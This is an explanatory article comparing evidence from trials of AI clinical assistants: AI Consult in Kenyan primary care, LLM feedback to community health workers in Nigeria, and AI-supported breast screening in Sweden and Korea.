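Even if clinicians had followed AI Consult more fully, the trial probably wouldn't have produced a clear result, because treatment rarely failed. Suppose that one in five visits with AI Consult ended with a red alert unresolved, as in the earlier study after coaching, and that treatment failed twice as often after those visits as after the rest. The second assumption is plausible because reviewers in the earlier study found treatment errors about twice as often when the tool's final rating of the treatment was red as when it was green.

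On these assumptions, visits with unresolved alerts would account for 34 of the 102 failures. If resolving every alert had prevented half of those, 17 fewer patients would have had a failure, and the rate would have fallen from 2.2% to 1.8%. Detecting a fall that small would take a trial of roughly 70,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%.

Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave a higher figure of about 139,000 patients, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. A small effect could still matter, because Penda has about 400,000 visits a year and the hypothetical reduction would prevent nearly 1,500 failures annually.

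Following every alert would also mean following the bad ones. Of the alerts that officers rejected outright, 206 contained good advice and 17 contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, so accepting them all would add about 12 good decisions for each bad one. That ratio is favourable unless each bad decision does much more harm than each good one does good.

In the formula for an alert's benefit, the limiting term here is probably the average gain from acting on a correct alert. In a statement from the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, the trial team says that many people who visit a primary care clinic have illnesses that get better without treatment, and argues that even much better clinical reasoning may therefore change patients' outcomes only slightly. For example, a clinician who stops prescribing antibiotics for colds makes fewer errors, but the colds last just as long.

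Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a prompt from AI Consult led her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without the prompt, she says, she would have sent him home. He might then have seemed well two weeks later, and the trial would have counted his treatment as a success.

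Patients' behaviour after a visit can make worse care look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Perhaps some patients felt that a visit without antibiotics had not dealt with their problem. If so, a tool that discourages needless prescriptions could lead more patients to return to a clinic, which might count as treatment failure in the trial.

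The comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, at largely the same clinics, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool until the earlier study ended. In that study, clinicians with the tool gradually triggered fewer red alerts, which suggests they were learning from it. Any habits the comparison group kept from using the tool would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

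### Physicians who examined the same patients

The Kenyan reviewers judged diagnoses and treatment plans mainly from clinicians' notes. That could exaggerate the benefit if a language model improves the notes more than the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, addressed this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, by having a physician also examine every patient.

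A community health worker saw each of the 660 patients first and drafted a plan with a diagnosis, tests and drugs. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, and later rated the draft and revised plans without being told which was which. The researchers arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia in patients with relevant symptoms.

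Health workers changed the drugs in 54% of plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. They said the model had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the draft plans, and the revisions lowered that share by only about one percentage point. That difference could be due to chance. The revised plans left out necessary drugs slightly less often but included more useless tests.

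Academic physicians, who saw only the written records, were more impressed. They reviewed 59 patients, chosen mostly because the treating physician had seen a risk of serious harm or a large difference between the two plans. The table shows by how many percentage points the revisions reduced each problem.

| Problem in the plan | Academic physicians | Physicians who examined the patient |
|---|---|---|
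| Any error | 15.8 | 3.6 |
| Risk of short-term harm | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | 8.4 | 6.5 |

All three of the academics' results were statistically significant and none of the treating physicians' were, although the treating physicians supplied only half as many ratings. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more for these patients, and the academics expected this to help more than the treating physicians did. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks, but the treating physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up the treatment.

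The laboratory results also show little benefit from the model. After its feedback, health workers added a net 42 tests for anaemia and urinary infection, of which two were positive. They dropped 31 malaria tests, of which one was positive. There was no clear improvement in how often their plans matched treatment to the test results.

The health workers did little to filter the advice. They followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. But the physician's plan is an imperfect standard, because physicians failed to order a test for about nine in ten of the anaemia cases that the researchers' screening found.

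The study can't show whether anyone's health would have improved, because patients received the physician's treatment, not the health worker's. But it makes the better notes in Kenya less convincing as evidence of better care, because the Kenyan reviewers, like the academics in Kano, had not met the patients.

### AI built into breast screening

The evidence is stronger when a model has one well-defined task. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* distinguishes finding abnormalities in images from open-ended diagnosis, and concludes that the benefits of AI are best supported in breast screening and colonoscopy.

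*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. In standard European screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software assessed each scan first and sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also marked suspicious areas (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026). These marks, like those colonoscopy software puts on possible polyps, point to disease the woman may already have.

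Radiologists still made the final decision, but the software could affect screening even if they ignored every mark, because two people would still read the high-risk scans. In Kenya, by contrast, an officer who dismissed every alert would have practised almost as if the tool did not exist.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. Specificity was 98.5% in both, so the extra detection did not come with more false alarms. In an earlier analysis of the trial, radiologists had 44.2% fewer scans to read with AI, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The same review describes a Korean study in which one radiologist read each scan. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI help and 5.01 without it. This suggests that advice about the image can help even when the software doesn't decide how many people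 read it.

Finding a cancer is closer to a health benefit than writing a better note, but it doesn't always prevent a death. The Swedish researchers therefore used interval cancers as their main measure. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, and they are often more aggressive. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76, or 12% fewer with AI. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening on this measure.

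The raw counts help to explain why detection improved more clearly than interval cancers did:

| | AI group | Standard group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In groups of almost equal size, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. If those 11 had been the only extra cancers found, the detection rate would have risen to about 77%. Some of the other 65 may reflect chance differences between the groups. The rest would probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused symptoms.

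Earlier treatment could save some of these women's lives, but others may get treatment they don't need. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that studies of later screening rounds would help establish the long-term benefits and risks. If the AI mostly leads to earlier diagnoses, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round.
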